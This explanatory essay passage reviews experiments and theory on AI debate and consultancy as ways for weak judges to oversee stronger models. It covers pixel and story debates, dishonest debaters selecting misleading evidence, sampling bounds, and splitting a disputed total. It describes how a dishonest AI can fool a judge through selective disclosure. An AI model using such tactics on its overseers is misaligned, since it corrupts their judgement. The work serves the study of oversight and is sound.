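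| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie not announced | Debate, lie announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the version without an announcement, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Irving and colleagues found the announcement crucial, because a liar who has named a digit cannot switch to another that fits the pixels already shown. The judge lost much of the advantage of choosing between two announced digits instead of ten, because the liar could try all nine false digits on each picture and won if any of them worked.

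In most of the successful lies, the dishonest player claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have shown that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. But the rules allowed players to reveal only stroke pixels, so the judge could never see direct evidence that a stroke was absent.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel but make any number of claims about the rest. If one debater described a pixel falsely, the other could reveal it and win, so leaving a description unchallenged amounted to accepting it. In informal games between people who knew how to play, lying was extremely difficult. Irving and colleagues left formal tests of this game to later work.

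### Four cells out of 36

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A 2026 successor also compared it with consultancy. It divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four of them, or 11% of the picture. The pictures came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The experiment used each collection in its original form and in a "whitened" form, which gives every class the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels, so that only subtler patterns distinguish the classes.

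In consultancy, one agent named a class and showed four cells to support it. In debate, the first agent named a class and chose two of the four cells, while an opponent chose the other two to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The judge saw four cells in both setups and could not ask for more. The first agent could see the whole picture, but it aimed only for a high score from the judge, so it named the true class only when doing so helped its score.

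The experimenters first trained a judge on randomly chosen cells, then froze it so that it could not adapt to the agents. The last three columns below show how often the named class was correct. The strongest agents considered every possible move.

| Pictures | Classifier that sees the whole picture | Judge with four random cells | Average over all selections | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
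|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The average over all selections is the mean of the frozen judge's probabilities for each class across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, so it involves no choice of evidence. The predicted class is the one with the highest average.

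Debate beat consultancy on all six variants, by about 5 to 23 percentage points. But it beat the simple average on only three, by less than two points, and was up to four points worse on the other three. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from avoiding the harm a strong consultant did.

The experimenters also varied how hard the agents optimised. Each agent ranked its options and chose at random among the best few, with weaker agents choosing from a larger group and the weakest choosing cells entirely at random. As the consultant became stronger, the class it named was correct less often on every variant, falling by a total of 3.1 points on original MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level. Even at the best strength for each variant, with both debaters equally strong, it exceeded the simple average by at most 2.9 points.

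### Why a judge trained on random cells misreads selected ones

The frozen judge treats the cells it sees as a random sample, even when a consultant has chosen them, because it learned how likely each class is from randomly drawn cells. Suppose that for a picture of a shoe, one in every 1,000 sets of four cells looks convincingly like a bag. Random draws would rarely produce such a set, so mistakes on these sets barely affected the judge's training. But the picture has 58,905 sets of four cells, about 59 of which would be misleading, and a consultant that searches them all will find them.

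The consultant calls the shoe a bag only if the best set for "bag" scores higher than the best set for "shoe". In a wide search, both may score close to 100%, and the small difference between them is weak evidence of which class is true. A weaker consultant has to choose a class that scores well across a larger group of sets, so a few unusual sets matter less and the true class is more likely to score higher.

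An opponent helps because the first agent no longer controls all four cells. If a deception depends on a particular combination of cells, the opponent can add two cells that disrupt it. The experimenters concluded that, with a frozen judge, the opponent mainly kept the first agent from using these rare misleading combinations.

### Judges trained on selected cells

The experimenters then trained new judges on the cells the agents chose, together with the correct class. When a tempting pattern kept appearing with false claims, the judge learned to give it less weight, and the agents had to adjust. This produces something like a sceptical judge, although the judge learns from examples how the agents select cells instead of working it out by reasoning.

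The table gives the trained judges' accuracy. In two-turn debate, each agent reveals two cells at once, and in four-turn debate, they take turns revealing one cell at a time.

| Protocol | MNIST, judge does not see the claim | MNIST, judge sees the claim | FashionMNIST whitened, judge sees the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate | 92.3% | 93.3% | 75.3% |
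| Four-turn debate | 85.2% | 88.9% | 65.5% |

Debate had no clear advantage once the judge had learned how the agents selected evidence. Other scoring rules made little difference, and the best debate result on whitened FashionMNIST was 76.1%. The experimenters could not clearly explain why four-turn debates did worse than two-turn ones.

Consultancy gained the most from training the judge. On whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant named the right class 50.6% of the time with the frozen judge and 75.5% with a trained judge that saw the claim. Some of this difference may come from a weaker search, because agents facing trained judges considered at most 1,296 sets of cells per picture instead of all 58,905.

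A judge that saw the first agent's claim learned to accept it most of the time, but the judge was still useful. In training, it lost accuracy when it accepted a false claim that the cells could have exposed, so it learned to give such claims lower scores. The agent then usually scored best by naming the true class.

When the judge did not see the claim, shuffling the information about which agent had revealed each cell lowered its accuracy on MNIST from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debate and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debate. Shuffling made little difference for judges that saw the claim. Knowing who chose each cell may therefore have helped mainly by revealing which class the first agent was defending.

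One scoring rule failed because it let both agents name the same class before showing any cells. Neither could then gain from the judge's verdict, so neither had a reason to show informative cells. Judges that did not see the claims were right only about 58% of the time on MNIST, slightly less than with random cells. In the feature debate model, the debaters who play best also give the same answer as each other. The experimenters fixed the rule by having the second agent name its class only after all four cells were visible, which raised accuracy to 87.8% in two-turn debate.

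Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed. They argued that training it alongside the debaters would be a poor test, because this requires knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 experimenters argue that using a judge unaware of how the debaters select evidence tests the wrong thing, since a gain may come only from suppressing tricks that a better judge would see through. Both points are sound. Experiments with trained judges show what a judge could learn when correct answers are available, while those with fixed judges show the risk when a judge has learned only from unselected evidence.

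### Why four cells can identify a digit but not a proportion

The experimenters also tested a friendly selector, which knew the whole-picture classifier's answer and chose the four cells that best persuaded the frozen judge of it. The judge then did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the classifier on any variant. This shows that four cells can lead the judge to the right answer, but not that they prove it, because a selector with a different aim could often find four cells that led to a wrong one. The trained judges are better evidence, because they reached about 95% on MNIST with four cells chosen by a consultant that was not trying to tell the truth.

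Four cells can be enough to identify a digit because its parts depend on one another. A curved stroke in one cell and a gap in another can together rule out most of the ten digits. Each cell also has a fixed place in the picture, so an agent cannot move a stroke to make it more convincing. In the terms used for evidence pools, a few items have most of the strength, and the unseen cells would seldom change the answer.

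Four selected cells may be enough to identify a digit without showing what proportion of the picture is inked. Suppose the judge must decide how many of the 36 cells contain any ink. The debater arguing for a high number shows two cells with ink, and the debater arguing for a low number shows two without. They can do this for any picture with between 2 and 34 inked cells, so the judge sees two of each in all 33 cases. Training the judge on selected cells would help only if the positions or shapes of the strokes indicated how many cells were inked. Success at recognising digits from four cells therefore does not suggest that a judge could tell a 900/100 pool of hotel reviews from a 550/450 one.

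### Quotations from stories the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people about science fiction stories. The judge had not read the story and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. A consultant working alone had twice the allowance, so the limit per round was the same.

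The judge could ask questions and request further rounds, but each extra round reduced the judge's score. For a judge who was 80% sure of the correct answer, another round was worth requesting only if it raised that figure to about 83%. Debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after four.

| Debaters or consultants | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
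| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the study and did not perfectly control the comparison. They estimate that a perfect judge would have reached about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

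Judges saw 5.8% of the story in human consultancy and 3.5% in human debate, yet they made more mistakes in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent could have quoted that evidence, but whether this happens depends largely on the opponent's skill. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed.

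Debate showed no such advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of people. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it was so poor at defending false answers that judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that the advantage of debate could grow as AI systems get better at arguing and deceiving. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current AI debaters.

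These debates probably help partly by giving the judge access to a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debates can beat consultancy by bringing out evidence from the passage, and that later tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. Carro and colleagues, citing earlier research, likewise report that debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when debaters have no hidden text to draw on.

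Michael and colleagues used only questions that required more than one or two sentences of context, so a single quotation would rarely settle a question. But they did not ask how much of a story supported each answer, and an answer with little support overall could still be correct because of one scene. They expected missing evidence to become a bigger problem in consultancy when questions draw on more material.

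### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 judges who already held opinions on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both debaters, or the consultant, and drew on reference sources. The description of the protocol gives no figure for how much of those sources the judges saw. Judges could ask questions, but every session had three rounds.

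Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptical judges. Consultancy reduced the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to about 56%, while that of sceptical judges rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. For the sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

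The harm from a one-sided selection was clearest when judges who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. Judges still gave the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of these 140 sessions. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

These claims are closer to real disputes than questions about a short story are. But people could rely on what they already knew, so the gain does not measure how well they reasoned about evidence they had not seen. Rahman and colleagues did not vary how strongly the sources supported each claim.

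### When the judge can check a few statements

A judge that cannot read the source may benefit from checking particular statements against it. An experiment in 2026 tested this with 106 questions about three fictional worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers in three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, did not see the description. After reading the debate, it could ask another model whether the description supported a statement, which answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

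| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three per question. Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. In a smaller test that allowed 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. It would have made only about two at the error rate for five checks, so this is weak evidence that allowing many checks fixes the problem.

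The 70B judge most often went wrong after a misleading answer about an honest debater's statement. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". Better checking could prevent such errors.

The smaller judge's usual mistake is closer to the kind that selective disclosure causes. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes" and treated that as a reason to trust the debater's conclusion. As with the reviews in the hotel brochure, checking an item shows whether it is true but not whether it is typical or important.

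### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their advantage was greater general ability rather than access to hidden text. The judges read a finished debate and could not question the debaters. The researchers did not define a pool of evidence, so the share that the judges saw cannot be measured.

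People's accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate, but they started at only 41.3%, partly because the experimenters had balanced those who held a true general belief about the topic with those who held a false one. AI judges with no assigned beliefs usually started much higher:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
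| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The stronger models had less room to improve, so the comparison with people is uneven. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief, the models started near 50%. GPT-4o then gained about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10, both statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. Whether debate helps an AI judge therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and its prior beliefs.

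Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted verdicts by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges brought no further improvement. Combining verdicts can reduce individual errors, but if a balanced selection of evidence misleads every judge in the same direction, adding judges will not supply what was left out.

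### Support share and budget have not been varied together

No known debate experiment varies both the support share and the disclosure budget. The 2018 image experiment compared revealing four pixels with revealing six, but did not measure how much of a picture supported each digit. The 2026 version always showed four cells. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long to continue, so the amount of visible text varied between debates, but they did not set it as an experimental condition.

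The closest experiments outside debate each vary part of what is needed. Farina and colleagues varied the size of the pool and the budget, but used only one sender and the same urns throughout. They say the most closely related earlier experiments compared strategically selected evidence with randomly selected evidence, and varied neither the pool size nor the budget. They also mention a 2023 experiment by Penczynski and colleagues on how competition between senders affects disclosure. Koehler's study of false balance varied how far the economists agreed, but not the number of comments shown.

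The 900/100, 550/450 and 100/900 hotel pools, each run with budgets of 10 and 150 reviews per side, would be a good test of the feature debate model's predictions.

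## How much disclosed evidence is enough

Whether a budget of 10 or 150 reviews per side is large enough depends on what the judge wants to know about the hotel. Ten favourable reviews prove that at least ten guests liked it, but not that most did. The judge has seen enough evidence to answer a question if the unseen evidence could not change the answer, or has only a small, stated probability of changing it. When the answer is a number, the judge also has to decide how large an error would matter.

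### Certain and probable sufficiency

Research on explaining the decisions of AI classifiers has a formal version of this idea. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) treats a classifier as a rule that answers yes or no to a list of features, each with the value 0 or 1. Some of the features are a "sufficient reason" for the answer if the rule would give the same answer whatever values the others had. If the question is whether most of a hotel's 1,000 reviews are favourable, any 501 favourable reviews are a sufficient reason for yes. The owners of the 900/100 and 550/450 hotels can produce that many, but the owner of the 100/900 hotel has only 100.

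Certainty often requires a lot of evidence, so Subercaseaux and colleagues also use a weaker standard. A δ-sufficient reason only has to keep the answer the same with probability δ when the other features take random values. In their example, one feature has a weight of 1,000 and 999 others each have a weight of 1. The rule answers yes if the features equal to 1 have a total weight of at least 1,250. If all the features are 1, certainty requires 251 of them, the heavy one and any 250 others. But if each unseen feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the heavy feature alone makes yes at least 99.9999% likely, because about 500 of the others should be 1s and only 250 need to be.

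A debater can exploit that assumption. Suppose the heavy feature is 1 and all the others are 0, so the total is 1,000 and the right answer is no. If a debater arguing for yes shows the heavy feature, a judge who treats the rest as coin tosses is again 99.9999% sure, but of the wrong answer. The stricter standard prevents this because the debater doesn't have 250 more 1s to show.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines the weaker standard for any distribution of the unseen features, so a judge need not treat those features as coin tosses. But the judge still needs a reason to believe that the chosen distribution is right, and evidence that a debater selected rarely provides one.

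### Sufficient statistics and Keynes's weight of argument

Statisticians use "sufficient" differently. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information a sample contains about some quantity. If a judge draws five reviews at random from a very large pool, the number of favourable ones is a sufficient statistic for the support share, because the order of the draws adds no information about it. But four favourable reviews out of five would not prove that the share is above half. If exactly half of a hotel's reviews were favourable, five random draws would include at least four favourable ones about 19% of the time. If the owner instead chooses 501 favourable reviews to show, they prove that most of the 1,000 are favourable, but the exact share could still be anything from 50.1% to 100%.

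In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes gives the example of two urns, where we know that half the balls in the first are white but know nothing about the mix in the second. The chance of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the argument for that figure is weightier in the case of the first urn.

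Keynes wrote that, metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference. If a brochure has ten favourable and ten unfavourable reviews, each with a strength of 0.1, the difference is 0 and the sum is 2. With 100 of each, the difference is still 0 but the sum is 20.

Great weight does not guarantee sufficient disclosure. A judge who has read 998 of the 1,000 reviews, split 499 to 499, has nearly all the evidence, but the last two reviews will determine whether either side has a majority. A single order to close the hotel is far less evidence, but it settles whether the hotel can take guests tonight. Keynes denied that an argument of greater weight is more likely to be right. He also saw no evident principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, and doubted that his theory of weight had much practical significance.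 Philosophers still disagree about how to measure weight, as Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. Sufficiency is judged against a particular question and a tolerance for error, so it does provide a stopping point.

### Enough turns to show everything relevant

Kovařík and Carey guarantee a right answer in feature debates only if each debater alone has enough turns to show every relevant feature. With just one more relevant feature than turns, the error can be as large as possible.

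One such question asks whether several conditions all hold. Suppose a hotel counts as fully accessible only if it meets 11 requirements, and it meets all of them. Each debater has ten turns. The owner shows that the hotel meets ten requirements, while the critic talks only about the breakfast, which is irrelevant. If the judge initially gave the hotel a 1% chance of meeting the last requirement, the judge ends the debate thinking there is a 1% chance that the hotel is fully accessible, even though it is. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because the honest side has to show every relevant feature, while its opponent only has to avoid helping.

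This failure depends on the judge being naive. A sceptical judge would notice that the critic had ten chances to win the debate by showing an unmet requirement and took none of them. If the critic knows the hotel well and wants to win, their silence is strong evidence that the hotel meets all 11 requirements, and the owner hardly needs to show anything.

Scepticism helps less with parity questions, which ask whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of its 11 switches are up. A judge who has seen ten of the switches, and thinks the last is equally likely to be up or down, is still only 50% sure that the light is on. No single switch favours either side, so the judge can't infer much from what a debater leaves out. If the judge expects nearly every switch to be down, each one revealed to be up takes the judge from nearly certain that the light is off to nearly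 certain that it is on, or the reverse.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign for debates that fail in this way. If reversing the speaking order would greatly change the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from the truth. But this test would not flag the 900/100 brochure, which leaves the reader at 50%, because order makes no difference when the evidence is independent.

These limits apply to debates in which each side can only show items. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse debates in which one side can write out a whole calculation and the other can point to a single faulty step. For a light with 1,000 switches, their result implies that the judge needs to read only about 15 bits of the debate, and that no method would work with fewer than about ten. This holds only if the opponent can find the faulty step.

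### How quickly the unseen evidence stops mattering

When both sides show their strongest items first, the limit on the judge's error falls slowly if the items are equally strong. For 1,000 reviews with a strength of 0.1 each, the limit is 98 in log-odds after each side has shown ten, and each further pair reduces it by only 0.2.

The limit falls much faster if each side's best item has a strength of 2 and each later item is half as strong as the one before. A judge who knows about the halving can work out how little strength the unseen items have in total, but one who knows only that there are at most 1,000 items must allow for every unseen item being as strong as the last one shown.

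| Items shown per side | Largest error, equal strengths of 0.1 | Largest error, halving strengths, judge unaware of the pattern | Largest error, halving strengths, judge aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 3.8 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 96 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
| 250 | 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Ten items per side are therefore plenty for a judge who knows about the halving, but one who doesn't needs about 20 to be equally sure. For the equal reviews, even 250 items per side leave a possible error of 50.

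A reader who only wants to know which side has more evidence can sometimes stop sooner, once one side runs out. The budget must be one review more than the weaker side has, which means 101 reviews per side for the 900/100 hotel and 451 per side for the 550/450 hotel.

Kovařík and Carey use similar reasoning to end debates early. In the halving pool, the fourth item on each side has a strength of 0.25. If each side has ten turns, the six turns left after the fourth can add at most 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 to either side's total. If that is not enough to move the judge past the midpoint between the two answers, continuing would not change the winner. Stopping early saves time, but the calculation only predicts how the full debate would end, and the full debate may be misleading.

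They also give a guarantee for questions in which later features matter less by a known amount. The first feature can account for up to half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for up to a quarter, and so on. Each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature's value, which halves the range in which that value can lie. Either debater can keep the error small by starting with the leading digits of the most important features. If L is the largest possible difference between two answers, the error after N turns each is at most

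L / 2^√N, with √N rounded down.

This is L/1,024 after 100 turns each, even if the question depends on infinitely many features. The guarantee does not apply to hotel reviews of equal strength, because they have no such order of importance.

### How many random draws are enough

A judge can also draw items at random, so that neither debater chooses them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a sample is likely to be. In the version that *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives for draws without replacement, the probability that the average of n draws differs from the pool's average by ε or more is at most

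2 × exp(−2nε²/r²),

where r is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the pool. If favourable reviews count as 1 and unfavourable ones as 0, the average is the support share and r is 1.

Suppose the judge wants to estimate the share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The probability of a larger error must then be at most 0.05:

2 × exp(−0.02n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4.

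The judge needs 185 draws whether the pool holds 1,000 reviews or a million, because each draw's chance of being favourable equals the support share in both cases.

The judge needs slightly fewer draws when the pool is small. A sharper inequality in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) reduces the 185 draws to 156 for a pool of 1,000. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) describes such gains as negligible when the sample is no larger than roughly the square root of the pool's size.

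Telling two possible shares apart may take far fewer or far more draws. Suppose the judge knows that the share is either 90% or 55% and picks whichever is closer to the sample's share. The dividing line is 72.5%, so the judge errs only if the sample is off by at least 17.5 percentage points in the wrong direction. Because only one direction matters, the factor of 2 disappears, and n must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.175²), or 49 draws. The table uses the same method and allows a 5% chance of error each way.

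| Shares to tell apart | Draws from a very large pool | Draws from a pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 55% | 49 | 47 |
| 55% and 45% | 600 | 376 |
| 51% and 49% | about 15,000 | 939 |

By contrast, if the owner and the critic chose 49 reviews each, the 900/100 and 550/450 hotels would still look identical. Close splits are hard to tell apart even with random samples, because halving the difference between the two shares quadruples the number of draws needed from a large pool. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a cautious estimate, because it has to hold for every possible pool. A judge could tell 90% from 55% with 18 draws by choosing 90% whenever at least 14 were favourable.

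These figures apply only if the judge fixes the number of draws in advance. A judge who keeps drawing until the result looks convincing will be wrong more often than the figures indicate. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* provides limits that remain valid whenever the judge stops.

### How the margin of a claim affects the number of checks

Random selection can also test a debater's claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI researcher, Alice, who claims that most of the published papers in a field support a modelling assumption. Suppose there are 600 papers, and Alice names 400 that she says support it. If there is no majority, at most 300 do, so she is wrong about at least 100 of the 400. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 400 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing an error. If he makes eleven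 random picks, the chance that he finds no error is at most about 4%.

If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50. Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Each item gets a weight, and every set of items whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the first example, it takes 100 errors to change the conclusion, so each of the 400 papers gets a weight of 1/100 and the sensitivity is 4. In the second, each of the 50 papers gets a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. For a claim that all of n conditions hold, the sensitivity is n.

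If Bob picks items in proportion to these weights, his chance of finding an error in a false claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the judge can learn about the items only by asking for human judgments on them. The number of judgments the judge needs to be right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true, is at least 0.9 times the sensitivity, or at least 45 for the 50 papers.

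Bob does not have to know which papers Alice got wrong, only how her conclusion depends on them. But the debate rules avoid the hard cases by making Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to such errors. The rationale is that nobody should trust an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. An honest owner with 501 favourable reviews out of 1,000 would therefore lose a debate about whether most are favourable, unless they could find a less sensitive way to make the case.

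### Rare, duplicated and very strong items

A random sample is likely to miss a rare decisive item. Suppose a pool of a million documents contains one order to close the hotel. A sample of 185 has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of including it, and the judge would need to draw 950,000 documents to have a 95% chance. If none of the 185 is such an order, the judge can be 95% sure only that such orders make up less than about 1.6% of the pool, so there could still be about 16,000 of them. The same sample would still estimate the support share to within 0.1, because one document hardly affects a proportion.

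A critic who has read all the evidence can show in a single turn which claims are stronger. The judge then relies on the critic's knowledge and motives. If the critic misses the difference or chooses not to mention it, the debate will look the same as if the claims were equally strong.

Copies cause a different problem. Suppose again that the 1,000 reviews repeat ten observations, nine of them favourable, 100 times each. 185 random draws will still give a correct estimate of about 90% favourable. But a reader who treated the draws as independent evidence that the hotel is clean would reach log-odds of about +14.8, or odds of more than two million to one, when the ten observations justify only +0.8. Copies can also change the share of favourable reviews. An owner with 100 favourable and 900 unfavourable reviews could raise that share from 10% to 90% by adding 8,000 copies of a favourable review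 before the judge draws any.

More draws would not correct either mistake, but the critic could help by showing the judge that two reviews have the same wording or came from the same wedding party. Copies also make checking easier if the judge can identify them. Li and colleagues note that when many conditions all come down to the same question, one check is enough to test the claim that they all hold.

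A sample is an unreliable guide to the balance of evidence when a few items are very strong. Suppose the judge wants to know the total of 1,000 strengths to within 10, which means knowing the average to within 0.01. If every strength is 0.1 or −0.1, r is 0.2 and the judge needs 425 draws. If one item might have a strength of −10, r is 10.1 and the judge has to read all 1,000. A sample of 425 would probably miss such an item, and nothing in the other draws would suggest it exists.

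Debaters handle such items well because each side wants to show its strongest evidence. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that showing the most helpful features first is always best when a decision depends on a weighted total and each unseen feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one of their five-feature examples, showing the best two features gives the right answer with probability 7/8, compared with 1/8 for the worst two.

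### A pool that nobody has listed

All the sample sizes above assume that every item has the same chance of being drawn, which requires a list of the whole pool. If the judge draws from the reviews that a search engine shows first, Hoeffding's inequality applies only to those reviews. The limit on unseen evidence also requires knowing the maximum number of items. For example, 501 favourable reviews prove a majority only if the judge knows that there are at most 1,001 in total.

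Li and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their example, Alice divides the claim into one question for each published paper, and the rules depend on people to reject a faulty division. If she left out most of the unfavourable papers and nobody noticed, Bob could check every paper on her list and find nothing wrong.

Without a list of all the evidence, the debaters can still settle questions that do not depend on how much evidence there is. In a debate about a hotel, one closure order proves that an order was issued, and one unmet requirement proves that the hotel does not meet them all. Ten complaints prove that there are at least ten, but neither side can establish what share of the reviews are complaints.

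### Choosing between a sample and a debate

A judge needs a random sample from a listed pool to decide how common something is, such as what share of guests were satisfied or in what share of its tasks an AI agent followed its instructions. A debater's selection is better for questions that one item can settle, such as whether the agent ever deleted its logs. But if nobody produces such an item, the judge can conclude that none exists only if the opponent knows the pool well and has a reason to reveal one.

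Some questions need both a debater's selection of evidence and repeated sampling, because the answer depends on many small items and a few strong ones. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, a debater points out which step of a long calculation to examine, and the judge then repeatedly samples human judgments about that step. The number of samples grows with the square of the calculation's sensitivity to errors in those judgments.

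When the question is about the balance of evidence, each side could first show its ten strongest items, and the judge could then draw at random from the rest. Suppose all 1,000 hotel reviews have a strength of 0.1. After the first 20 reviews, 185 random draws let the judge estimate the total of the other 980 to within about 20, compared with 98 without the draws. For the hotel with 900 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, the remaining reviews add up to +80, so the sample leaves little doubt that the evidence is favourable.

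For the 550/450 hotel, they add up to only +10, so an error of 20 could reverse the verdict. About 363 draws would reduce the risk of getting the direction wrong to 5%. With the 20 chosen reviews, the judge would read 383 in total, compared with 901 if the debaters had to continue until the critic ran out of complaints.

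## Procedures for judging a claim that rests on thousands of items

The main answer to selective disclosure is for debaters to argue about totals instead of showing items. Irving and colleagues' halving method narrows a dispute over a false total down to one item. It can settle even a close split that would otherwise take hundreds of random draws.

### Splitting a disputed total

A catalogue is a list of the items in the pool, fixed before anyone chooses what to show. Suppose a catalogue lists a hotel's 1,000 reviews by number. The owner says 900 are favourable, while the critic correctly says 550.

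The owner must now divide the 900 between reviews 1–500 and reviews 501–1,000, and answers 450 and 450. The true figures are 280 and 270, so both counts are false. The critic picks the first half, the owner divides that count in the same way, and they continue:

| Split | Reviews the critic picks | Owner's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,000 | 900 | 550 |
| 1 | 1–500 | 450 | 280 |
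| 2 | 251–500 | 220 | 140 |
| 3 | 376–500 | 105 | 70 |
| 4 | 376–438 | 53 | 36 |
| 5 | 408–438 | 26 | 18 |
| 6 | 408–423 | 13 | 9 |
| 7 | 408–415 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 412–415 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 412–413 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 413 | 1 | 0 |

The judge reads review 413, finds a complaint and rejects the owner's total. If the owner had put the whole error in one half and given a true count for the other, the critic would have picked the half with the error. If the true total had been 900, the owner could have given true counts throughout, and the last review would have matched the owner's description whichever halves the critic picked. Narrowing a million reviews to one would take only 20 splits.

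*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) proves a general version, called certifiable sum. Two competing parties each state a total and defend it against the other, so the judge checks two items in all. If at least one party is honest, the judge learns the exact total. The method works for any sum of numbers attached to items, so debaters could also use it for the balance of evidence strength. The owner of the 900/100 hotel would then claim +80 instead of 900.

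Canetti and colleagues designed the method to determine which of two machine-learning models is more accurate when each check is expensive, as with a laboratory experiment on a protein. They say research on AI debate has very different methods and goals from theirs, so applying the method to hotel reviews or an AI agent's records is an extension of their result.

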